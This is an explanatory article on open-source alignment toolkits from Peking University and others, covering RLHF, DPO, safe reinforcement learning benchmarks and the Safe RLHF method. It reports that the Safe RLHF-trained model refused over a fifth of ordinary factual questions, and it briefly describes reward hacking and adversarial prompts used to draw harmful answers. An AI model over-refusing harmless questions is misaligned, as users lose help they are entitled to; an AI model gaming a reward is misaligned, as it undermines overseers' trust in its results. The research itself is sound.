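# Academic open-source alignment toolkits and who can do AI safety research

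## What alignment toolkits do, and what else safety research needs

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. An alignment toolkit is reusable code, often with data and trained models, for training or testing AI systems to behave as intended. University groups, non-profits and companies have released many of these toolkits for free. Their makers hope this will let more people do work that otherwise happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is hard to establish whether free toolkits have had that effect, because the field grew fast over the same years for other reasons, and a toolkit would have gained users even if it brought no one new into the field.

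*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey led from Peking University, splits the field into training systems to be aligned and gathering evidence about whether they are. Toolkits divide in much the same way. Some train models, and a few of these keep a separately measured harm below a limit during training. Others are evaluation harnesses, which run many tests on a model in a fixed way and compute the scores.

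### Training a model on human preferences

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text from the internet, which makes it a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with scraps of web text. Post-training is all the training that turns such a model into an assistant or agent. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer.

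The standard recipe comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts to imitate good answers written by about 40 contractors.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, six for four outputs and 36 for nine. People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

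The comparisons train a reward model, which gives each output a score for how much people would prefer it. It is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of contests between two items, connects those numbers to human choices. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

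Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101 and 100 would also give 73%.

Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the contractor picked A and 1.31 if the contractor picked B, and the second case produces a much larger correction. The data are noisy, though. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose data they had not trained on.

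The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each complete answer is a rollout. The quantity to maximize is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\text{score} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

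Here $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability the model now gives to its answer, $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. Without the penalty, a model can start producing text unlike anything the contractors compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. It may then produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Ji and colleagues treat this failure, reward hacking, as one of the two main ways alignment goes wrong.

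Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that has its own limit on how far the model moves. The penalty above measures drift since the start of the whole stage, while PPO limits the change in each update. It compares the probability of each word before and after the update. Once the update has pushed the ratio of the two outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction.

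The recipe worked well enough that contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues caution that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

The recipe is also awkward to run, because the computer typically has to hold three or four models in memory at once. Two later methods remove parts of it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log(p_{\text{now}}/p_{\text{start}})$. The model then trains directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no rollouts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, keeps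 the rollouts but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. Lambert (2026), who has built several well-known models with DPO, roughly estimates in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that it achieves 80% or more of the final performance for far less money and effort.

### Six inputs

A safety experiment may need code, data, model weights, computing power, engineering skill and access to proprietary models. A toolkit supplies code, usually some data, and sometimes weights.

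Free code is now plentiful. Lambert lists TRL, Open Instruct, veRL and OpenRLHF among the tools for reinforcement learning on language models, and he thinks the technical barriers to entry are lower than ever. He worked on the first two, so he knows the subject well but has a stake in it.

Data cost more, and open groups could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that Lambert estimates for preference data budgets. Universities also have no source of real users' prompts comparable to OpenAI's, whose customers supplied most of the prompts for InstructGPT. To test how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These versions won only 27% to 30% of comparisons against a GPT-3 of the same size fine-tuned on the contractors' answers. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, which favored the company's data, but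 they did represent what real users wrote.

Researchers need a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, to retrain it or study its internals. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so outside researchers depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In early 2023 the leading open-weight models came from Meta, under licences that ruled out commercial use.

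Projects vary widely in how much computing power they use. At the low end, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors each. Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is nearer the high end. According to Lambert, its reinforcement learning stage took about 28 days on 224 processors. That is roughly 150,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour). A single eight-processor machine would need more than two years to do the same work, even if the model fitted in its memory.

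Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the last few runs. For Tülu 3, a family of models from the same institute, the team first ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models. A paper that reports only its final run can therefore make the work seem to have needed much less computing power than it did.

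Engineering skill is harder to see from outside. Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts and catalogued more than 20 details that someone has to get right. One is padding, the filler that brings texts of different lengths to the same size. Many programmers use the end-of-text marker as filler. Because the training code ignores padding, it then also ignores the markers that show where texts really end, and the model never learns to stop writing. Another is dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout is left on, the probabilities that PPO compares change from one calculation to the next, even when the model hasn't changed.

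DPO had a similar problem, even though it is a simple method. Rafailov and colleagues posted it in May 2023, but according to Lambert no clearly important model used it until that autumn, when several teams found that it needed an unusually low learning rate. A good toolkit includes some of this knowledge in its default settings, which may be more useful to a newcomer than the code itself, since an experienced engineer could rewrite the code.

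Researchers sometimes need access to a proprietary model because they are studying that model, and no toolkit can replace it. Often they use the model to help carry out other research. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to judge their summaries, and the Tülu 3 team drew part of its training data from GPT-4o. Although the code and data for such work are open, the work still depends on a company's product. If the company withdraws the model, nobody can rerun the experiment exactly.

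A toolkit should therefore widen participation most among people who have a few processors and an open-weight model but lack working code. It changes little for someone with no processors.

### What counts as academic, and what to ask

Here, a release counts as academic if people who work or study at a university led it. DPO clearly qualifies, but many other releases have mixed origins. The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit, and EleutherAI, which builds open models and testing software, began as a group of volunteers. Huang's paper involved researchers from the company Hugging Face, the Mila institute at the Université de Montréal, and the Chinese games company NetEase. Such projects are included because they provide much of the software that university researchers use every day. Their origins still matter when assessing who can do safety research, because a company partner may have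 contributed processors and engineers that people who download the software don't have.

Four questions apply to every release: who used it, whether its results reproduce, what it costs to run, and which research questions it favoured.

The second question matters especially in this field, where results are, in Lambert's words, "often noisy and hard to reproduce". Four years after OpenAI's summarization work, Huang and colleagues published the first open reproduction of its scaling behaviour. They used four random seeds and reported their failed runs. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Both are more than twice its size, so this is weaker evidence of a successful reproduction than the trend across their own models, which improved with size as OpenAI's had.

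Researchers tend to run the experiments that their tools make cheap. Huang and colleagues chose summarization partly because summaries are short and bad ones are easy to spot. A general assistant is more expensive to train and harder to judge. In *The RLHF battle lines are drawn*, a 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert suggested that academics study a single module of the system, such as the reward model, at a scale they could afford. DPO then made one kind of experiment very cheap, and many papers proposed variants of its formula. Lambert now holds that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data. If he is right, a good deal of academic effort went into work that the tools made easy but that yielded small gains.

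### Why use is hard to measure

The first question, who used it, looks like the simplest, because public counters seem to answer it. The three common ones are all weak.

A star on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, is a bookmark. People can star a project with one click, without installing it, and they usually leave the star in place after losing interest. Stars measure attention, and projects with a famous name or a well-timed announcement tend to get more of them.

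Downloads track use more closely, but automated systems can account for a large share of them. Many software projects reinstall everything they depend on each time a programmer changes the code, so one busy team can generate thousands of downloads. Downloads can also undercount use when a laboratory copies the code once and shares it internally.

Citations at least come from people doing research. But researchers often cite a toolkit as related work without ever running it, and others run it but cite nothing, or cite only the method it implements. Citation counts also miss company engineers who use a toolkit but never publish. Citations reward papers more than working software. Lambert recalls, for example, many papers from the height of the argument over DPO and PPO that reported remarkable scores but whose models hardly anyone went on to use.

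Better evidence takes more work to collect. It can include methods sections that name the toolkit and its version, models released with the settings used, and reports of bugs that only someone running the code could have encountered. Even this evidence doesn't show whether the toolkit made the research possible. A group that would otherwise have written its own PPO code or quickly found another library would leave the same evidence as a group that could not have started without the toolkit.

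## OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium: safe reinforcement learning at Peking University

The oldest tools covered here train simulated robots using safe reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward while keeping a separately measured cost below a limit. OpenAI released the first of these tools for free in November 2019. Within a few years its code had become hard to run, and a group at Peking University rebuilt and greatly expanded it.

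Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and some errors do damage. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts and could hit someone nearby. Most researchers avoid this danger by training in simulators. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that simulators would prove too crude for problems that involve people, so more training would move into the real world.

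### Limits instead of fixed penalties

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward. OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too low relative to the pay, reckless driving is profitable, and if it is too high, the car may never learn to drive. The designer may know what collision rate is acceptable, but can't work out in advance which fine would produce it. Ray and his co-authors therefore proposed that designers set the acceptable collision rate and let the training algorithm find the fine.

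The mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task through its states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, should solve

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

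where $J_R$ is the expected total reward over an episode, $J_C$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step costs 1, and $d$ is 25. The robot may therefore spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth still meets a limit of 25. Some stricter versions limit the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes, but the benchmarks described here use the plain average.

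The Lagrangian method is the standard way to solve the problem. It turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price, the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

Training alternates between two steps. PPO or a similar algorithm improves the policy at the current price. Then the program changes the price according to how far the cost is from the limit:

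$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and a risky shortcut adds 10 to the reward and 12 to the cost. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 points, so training favours it. If the total cost is 45, 20 over the limit of 25, $\lambda$ rises to 0.7 and the shortcut is worth only 1.6 points. After another such update, $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the shortcut is worth −0.8 points, so training starts to discourage it. Once the total cost falls below 25, $\lambda$ decreases again.

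Because $\lambda$ reacts only after the cost has changed, the cost tends to swing above and below the limit. A larger $\eta$ makes the swings worse, while a smaller one slows training. If $\lambda$ starts high, the agent explores cautiously but may never learn the task.

Ray and his co-authors tested the method on 18 tasks in which a simulated robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box among obstacles. PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with the multiplier added, reduced the cost above the limit to under 3% of plain PPO's. But it earned only 24% of plain PPO's reward, and almost none with a four-legged robot. A rival method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. It kept 78% of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. These results contradicted a 2017 paper in which Achiam, who helped make the benchmark, and other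 colleagues introduced CPO and reported that it did better than Lagrangian methods.

### From OpenAI's code to OmniSafe

OpenAI released Safety Gym, which contained the simulated tasks, and Safety Starter Agents, which contained code for four algorithms. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *OmniSafe* that nobody had updated the starter agents since their release. The agents needed version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine learning library whose developers had stopped supporting that version years earlier. Safety Gym had a similar weakness because it connected to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, through a library that required particular versions of a compiler and whose development stopped after 2021. A student who wanted to run the benchmark in 2023 first had to set up a software environment from 2019.

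The Peking group replaced both parts. Its leading developer, Jiaming Ji, is also the first author of the survey *AI Alignment*. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a new set of tasks that connects to MuJoCo directly and installs with a single command. The group kept Safety Gym's three robots and its goal, button and push tasks, and credits it as their inspiration. The visible presence of OpenAI's designs in the later work is firmer evidence that Safety Gym was used than any download count would be.

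OmniSafe replaces the starter agents. Its preprint lists 33 algorithms, and the toolkit is designed to run them on different tasks without separate connecting code for each pairing. Two layers, the Wrapper and the Adapter, handle most of the connection. The Wrapper sits next to the simulated task and rescales the robot's actions, normalizes the sensor readings and restarts finished episodes. The Adapter sits between the Wrapper and the learning algorithm and supplies data in the form the algorithm needs, whether the data come from a live simulation, a stored dataset or a learned model of the environment.

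Researchers can also change the mathematical problem by swapping the Adapter, without rewriting the learning code or the task. One alternative to the standard formulation, Sauté reinforcement learning, tells the agent how much of its cost allowance remains. Another ends the episode as soon as the cost passes the limit. For ordinary use, a few lines of code can name an algorithm and a task and start training.

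The group released a second library, Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), which puts each algorithm in a single file. This makes parts harder to recombine, but it lets a newcomer read one method from beginning to end.

### Sixteen algorithms in 54 environments

Safety-Gymnasium's tasks include running as fast as possible, following a circle, reaching goals, pushing boxes and pressing buttons. Its constraints include pillars the robot must not touch, hazardous areas it must not enter, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The running tasks have the simplest cost, which is 1 for each step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise. In other tasks, the agent sees only camera images, several agents control parts of one body, or two robotic hands throw and catch a ball.

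Ji and colleagues used SafePO to study 16 algorithms in 54 of these environments. Forty-six were for single agents and eight were for multiple agents, so no algorithm ran in all 54.

In the six single-agent running tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% compared with plain PPO and earned 45% less reward. On average across these tasks, every safe algorithm stayed within the cost limit, and all earned similar rewards. Such tasks no longer separate good algorithms from mediocre ones, because the robot only has to run more slowly.

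Navigation was much harder, partly because the layout changes at random. When a simulated car had to press buttons while avoiding obstacles, plain PPO's safety violations totalled 16 times the permitted limit. None of the eight safe algorithms earned more than 8% of PPO's reward, and the one that earned 8% also exceeded the limit.

The study also confirmed that costs under the Lagrangian method swing widely. Adding a PID controller, a standard engineering device that also responds to how fast the cost is changing, reduced the time spent far above the cost limit. The *Case Study* in OmniSafe's online documentation likewise reports that PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reach the highest rewards during training but that their violations fluctuate strongly.

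These swings matter because the research was originally meant to keep agents safe while they learn. Ray and his co-authors had already noted that standard algorithms of this kind must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A policy that meets the limit at the end of training may have broken it thousands of times before then. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but they would defeat the purpose of the research if a real robot were training among people.

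### Why the same algorithm gets different scores

Most safe algorithms in these libraries are extensions of ordinary ones such as PPO. To check the ordinary versions, the OmniSafe team compared them with two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, on the running tasks. The comparison ignores cost and looks only at reward. These are the average scores for PPO:

| Simulated body | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
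|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 677 | 763 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 | 3,748 | 3,304 |

The tasks and the algorithm's name are the same in every column, but the best score for Ant is more than twice the worst, and no library scores best on every task. Ji and colleagues concluded that their code was reliable. The scores do show that it is competitive, but also that "PPO" alone is too imprecise a description for anyone to reproduce a result.

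Part of the spread is due to chance. Tianshou's standard deviation on Ant is about 1,416, more than half its average score, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the average a lot.

The length of training matters at least as much. The training curves for this comparison stop at one million steps, but the preprint also reports runs of ten million steps, in which OmniSafe's PPO scored about 5,978 on Ant and 6,922 on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah score is nearly double OmniSafe's score in the table and higher than either rival's in the shorter runs. An implementation that improves slowly but steadily can therefore compare poorly or well depending on when training stops.

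The settings also differed, with Stable-Baselines3 using separate ones for each task and OmniSafe using one set throughout. Tuning probably accounts for the large lead of Stable-Baselines3 on Swimmer, which is known to be sensitive to the discount factor, the number that sets how much future reward counts. A reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value with a factor of 0.99, a common choice, and for 99% with 0.9999. But tuning can't explain all the differences in scores, because Stable-Baselines3 scored below OmniSafe on four of the six bodies.

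Other choices are harder to spot in the code. Some versions of PPO stop an update early once the policy has moved too far, while others rely on PPO's usual limit alone. Some rescale sensor readings so that large numbers don't outweigh small ones. Programmers must also decide how to treat an episode that runs out of time. If the code treats the time limit like a fall, the agent learns to expect no reward after that point, even though a robot that was running well would have kept earning it. The libraries can differ in several of these ways at once, so readers can't tell from the comparison which choice caused which gap.

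The same problem affects the safe algorithms. On the Humanoid running task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of plain PPO's reward in SafePO but 7% in OpenAI's starter agents, and both versions stayed within the cost limit. A researcher who tests a new algorithm against the weaker version could report a tenfold improvement that comes entirely from the choice of library.

The Peking group's two libraries give closer results. PPO-Lagrangian scored 3,262 on Ant in OmniSafe and 3,222 in SafePO. On Hopper it scored 962 and 1,348, but the OmniSafe runs had a standard deviation of 753. Running every algorithm in one library still makes comparisons within a paper fairer, because any quirks in the underlying code affect them all.

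The journal version of *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), published in September 2024, omits the comparison with Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3 and refers readers to the online documentation for detailed results. This is probably for lack of space, since the main text fills only four pages. The team still says it tested its algorithms for consistency with the original papers, but the article leaves out the numbers that complicate this claim.

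### Users, hardware and upkeep

In July 2026, OmniSafe had about 1,100 stars and 159 forks on the GitHub page of PKU-Alignment, the name under which the group publishes its code. Safety-Gymnasium had 571 stars and 81 forks, and SafePO had 415 stars and 61 forks. A fork is a personal copy of the code, which people often make to change it, so it suggests slightly more serious interest than a star. The group's later project for language models had more stars than OmniSafe, about 1,600, but fewer forks, 133. These counts don't show which countries or fields the users come from, or how many of them finished a piece of research.

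Evidence of use in research can be ambiguous. For example, a record at TIB, the German national library of science and technology, lists the test tasks of a paper on agents that learn unknown safety constraints. The tasks, Safe Navigation-Circle, Safe Navigation-Goal and Safe Velocity-Half Cheetah, match Safety-Gymnasium's task families, but the record doesn't name the software.

The hardware needs are modest. SafePO's standard single-agent networks have two hidden layers of 64 units each, or 256 for the more complicated robots. With 60 inputs and two outputs, the smaller network has about 8,000 parameters, compared with 1.3 billion for the smaller InstructGPT model discussed earlier. MuJoCo runs on ordinary processors, so a student can train one agent on a single desktop computer. The robotic-hand tasks are an exception because their simulator relies on a graphics processor.

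A full comparison requires more computation. Running nine algorithms on all 46 single-agent environments with three random seeds each would take 1,242 training runs. Ray and colleagues foresaw this problem and recommended six tasks for researchers with limited computing budgets.

Free code should therefore make a large difference in safe reinforcement learning, where working software was scarcer than processors. But the tools had substitutes. Ji and his co-authors compared SafePO with another open library, RL-Safety-Algorithms, and with the original code for one of the methods. Some OmniSafe users would have managed with those or repaired OpenAI's code themselves. The clearest beneficiaries were probably students who knew the mathematics but had no experienced engineer to help them.

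Upkeep depends on a small group. All ten OmniSafe authors worked at Peking University, two of them listed student e-mail addresses, and Chinese public research programmes paid for the work. Students will graduate, grants will end, and PKU-Alignment now describes its focus as the alignment of language models. If the robot tools lose their maintainers, users will be left with unmaintained software, as Safety Gym's users were. Another group could take over the code, as the Peking group did with Safety Gym, but maintaining someone else's software leads to few publications.

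### Is a known cost function a good model of safety?

Ray and his co-authors argued that explicit limits suit safety problems in general. Safety engineers already work by identifying hazards and keeping systems away from them. Reducing risk past a certain point usually brings no useful benefit, and a limit can express that point directly. Rules about harm may also carry over between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies in every factory, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

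They also set out the main objection. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and if it omits a kind of harm, an agent can stay within the cost limit and cause that harm anyway. Constraints may then only move the alignment problem from the reward to the cost. For example, the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task includes a fragile vase. The designers attached no cost to hitting it, presumably to keep the task simple, so a robot can knock it over and still get a perfect safety score.

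Safety-Gymnasium defines harm by tests that a computer can apply at every step, such as whether the robot is above the speed limit. Ray's list of possible applications includes systems that answer questions about medical emergencies, but nobody knows how to write a comparable test for misleading medical advice. Deciding what counts as harm is often the hardest part of the problem, and researchers who use the benchmark start with that already decided.

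Much of the field accepts this division of labour. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois, explicitly takes human preferences as already defined. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't fully cover the safety concerns that arise when people and AI systems work together, and that simulation results may not transfer to real applications. The tools reinforce the division by making it easy to produce papers that test a new algorithm against a known cost function.

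Ray answered the objection by arguing that people can teach a cost function the same way they teach a reward function, by judging examples. He and his co-authors conjectured that separating the two would make safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. Their experiments did not test this, because every task came with a cost function already written.

Other researchers have since worked on the missing step. Beuret describes two ways for an agent to learn a cautious constraint. One uses recorded behaviour labelled safe or unsafe, and the other uses comparisons between pairs of examples and needs no unsafe behaviour. Simulated tasks with a known cost are useful for this work because a researcher can hide the cost formula from the agent, let it learn from examples, and then check what it learned against the formula.

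Such a check works only where a correct formula exists, so it can't show how well the method works when people disagree about what is harmful or fail to notice harm. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat good scores in Safety-Gymnasium as evidence that an AI system is safe in general. It is weaker against the Lagrangian method, which works the same way whether the cost comes from a formula or from human judgments. The Peking group later applied that method to language models, using a cost learned from people.

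## Safe RLHF and BeaverTails: training language models under a harm limit

The Peking University group applied the Lagrangian method to language models in 2023. It needed a replacement for the cost formulas in its robot tasks, so it paid people to judge answers and trained a model to predict their judgments. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the training method and the resulting models, named Beaver. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the data. The group released the code, the data and its trained scoring models.

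Safe RLHF addresses the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that refuses every request does no harm but is useless, while one that answers everything will sometimes help with a crime. In ordinary RLHF, annotators give one overall preference, so each has to decide individually how much harm to accept for a useful answer. In Safe RLHF, they judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the training algorithm balances the two.

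### Two judgments of the same answer

In the first of two stages, annotators read a question and its answer together and check the pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm, child abuse and controversial politics. A pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. A pair with a harmful question can still be safe if the answer removes the risk, for example by rebutting a racist claim.

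In the second stage, annotators rank several answers to the same question twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In the harmlessness ranking, they must place safe answers above unsafe ones. In the helpfulness ranking, they ignore law and morality, so if someone asks for a plan to commit a crime, they rank the more detailed and workable plan as more helpful. The method depends on this because the harmlessness ranking already accounts for the harm.

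The questions came from two public collections, one of which contained prompts that Anthropic's testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Ji and colleagues took the opening question of each conversation and had Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from Stanford, write several answers. The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, built from 16,851 questions. On average, more than three people labelled each question-answer pair. The dataset also has 361,903 ranked pairs of answers for each of the two criteria.

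The group hired 70 annotators through a labelling firm, AIJet Data, and rejected every batch of their work for the first two weeks. Researchers and annotators disagreed about whether a factual mistake makes an answer harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. Agreement between them started at 60% to 70% and took two months to reach about 90%. Much of the improvement came from breaking the safety judgment into 14 yes-or-no questions.

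### A cost scale with a fixed zero

The group trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. It trained a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings to give higher scores to more harmful answers.

Rankings alone can't support a limit on cost, because they fix only the gaps between scores, and a limit of 0 would mean nothing. The safe and unsafe labels solve this problem. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and give it a cost of 0. Each label then works like a comparison with that imaginary answer, and an answer with cost $C$ has

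$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C}}$$

Training pushes the cost above 0 for unsafe answers and below 0 for safe ones. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −3 to about 5%.

The language model then trains under a limit on average cost, as the robots did. Each answer's score is its reward minus its cost times the multiplier $\lambda$.

Suppose someone asks how to steal a car. A harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the harmful answer scores $3 - 2\lambda$ and the refusal scores $-1 + 3\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the harmful answer scores higher, by 2 to 0.5. When $\lambda$ is 1, the refusal scores higher, by 2 to 1. The scores are equal when $\lambda$ is 0.8, and the refusal scores higher at any larger value.

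The program adjusts $\lambda$ in the same way as for the robots, using a running average of the harm scores of recent answers. It also divides the combined training signal by $1 + \lambda$, so that a high $\lambda$ shifts the balance between the two aims without making every update larger.

### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B because it gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. They ran the whole process three times, each time collecting new labels on the latest model's answers. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model and added the prompts that drew harmful answers to their prompt set. One such prompt asked for a Python program that uses race to decide whether someone is a good government official, which the first Beaver model wrote and the third refused to write.

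On the group's evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the third and final Beaver model. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means it would be preferred to Alpaca in about 89% and 80% of comparisons, respectively.

These were large improvements for a small model in 2023, but the test closely resembled the training. The group's own crowdworkers decided which answers were harmful. The researchers designed some test prompts around the same 14 categories, took others from public datasets, and used a held-out tenth of their own attack prompts for the rest. The result is good evidence that Beaver learned the group's definition of harm, but much weaker evidence about anything outside it.

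The paper also doesn't report how often Beaver refuses harmless questions. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, later trained Llama 3.1 8B with Safe RLHF and measured its refusals. The model refused 21.2% of a set of ordinary factual questions, while models trained with two simpler methods based on DPO refused less than 7%.

Separate labels seem to have made annotators somewhat more consistent, though the advantage looks uncertain. In Dai's experiment, annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. In the larger BeaverTails release, they agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of harmlessness rankings, about the same as for the single preference in Dai's experiment. The samples differ, so the second result doesn't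 refute the first. Annotators agreed far more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether an answer was safe.

Training results support the split better. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 compare several trained models with the original Alpaca-7B. The Safe RLHF model won 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness. A model trained on a single combined ranking won 65.07% and 68.64%.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether adjusting the multiplier during training gave better results than fixing it. They trained models with the weight on cost fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, again using GPT-4 as the judge. Low weights made the models less harmless, and high weights made them less helpful. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the value where $\lambda$ settles should favour the same answers as Safe RLHF.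 The main practical gain may therefore be that Safe RLHF finds a workable weight in one training run, while searching by hand takes several.

### What other groups reused

Labels were probably the most expensive part of the release. The annotators earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times Beijing's minimum wage. Neither paper gives the total labeling cost. If all 70 people worked full time for eight weeks, their wages would have come to about $160,000 to $200,000 before the firm's fee, which is within Lambert's range for preference data budgets. Anyone who downloads the data avoids that expense and two months of resolving disagreements over guidelines.

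Three papers from 2025 show how useful this was to other researchers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Sony AI. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) came mostly from researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The third paper, by Liang's team at National Taiwan University, Texas A&M University and the software company Appier, used PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the Peking group that also rates helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

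| Work | What it reused | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | Code, settings, BeaverTails rankings, test questions | Added a safety margin during training and a statistical test afterwards |
| Pandit and colleagues | Training pipeline, reward model design, 550 examples | Built a new cost model and replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty |
| Liang and colleagues | Training settings, PKU-SafeRLHF data, Beaver's scoring models as judges | Dropped the cost limit and the reinforcement learning |

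Chittepu's paper is the clearest example of the code in real use. Its experiments build on the Peking group's code and keep the original settings except where noted. They also show that the code still worked two years after its release, on newer models than it was written for. The Peking group itself has extended the approach to models that take images as well as text, in Safe RLHF-V.

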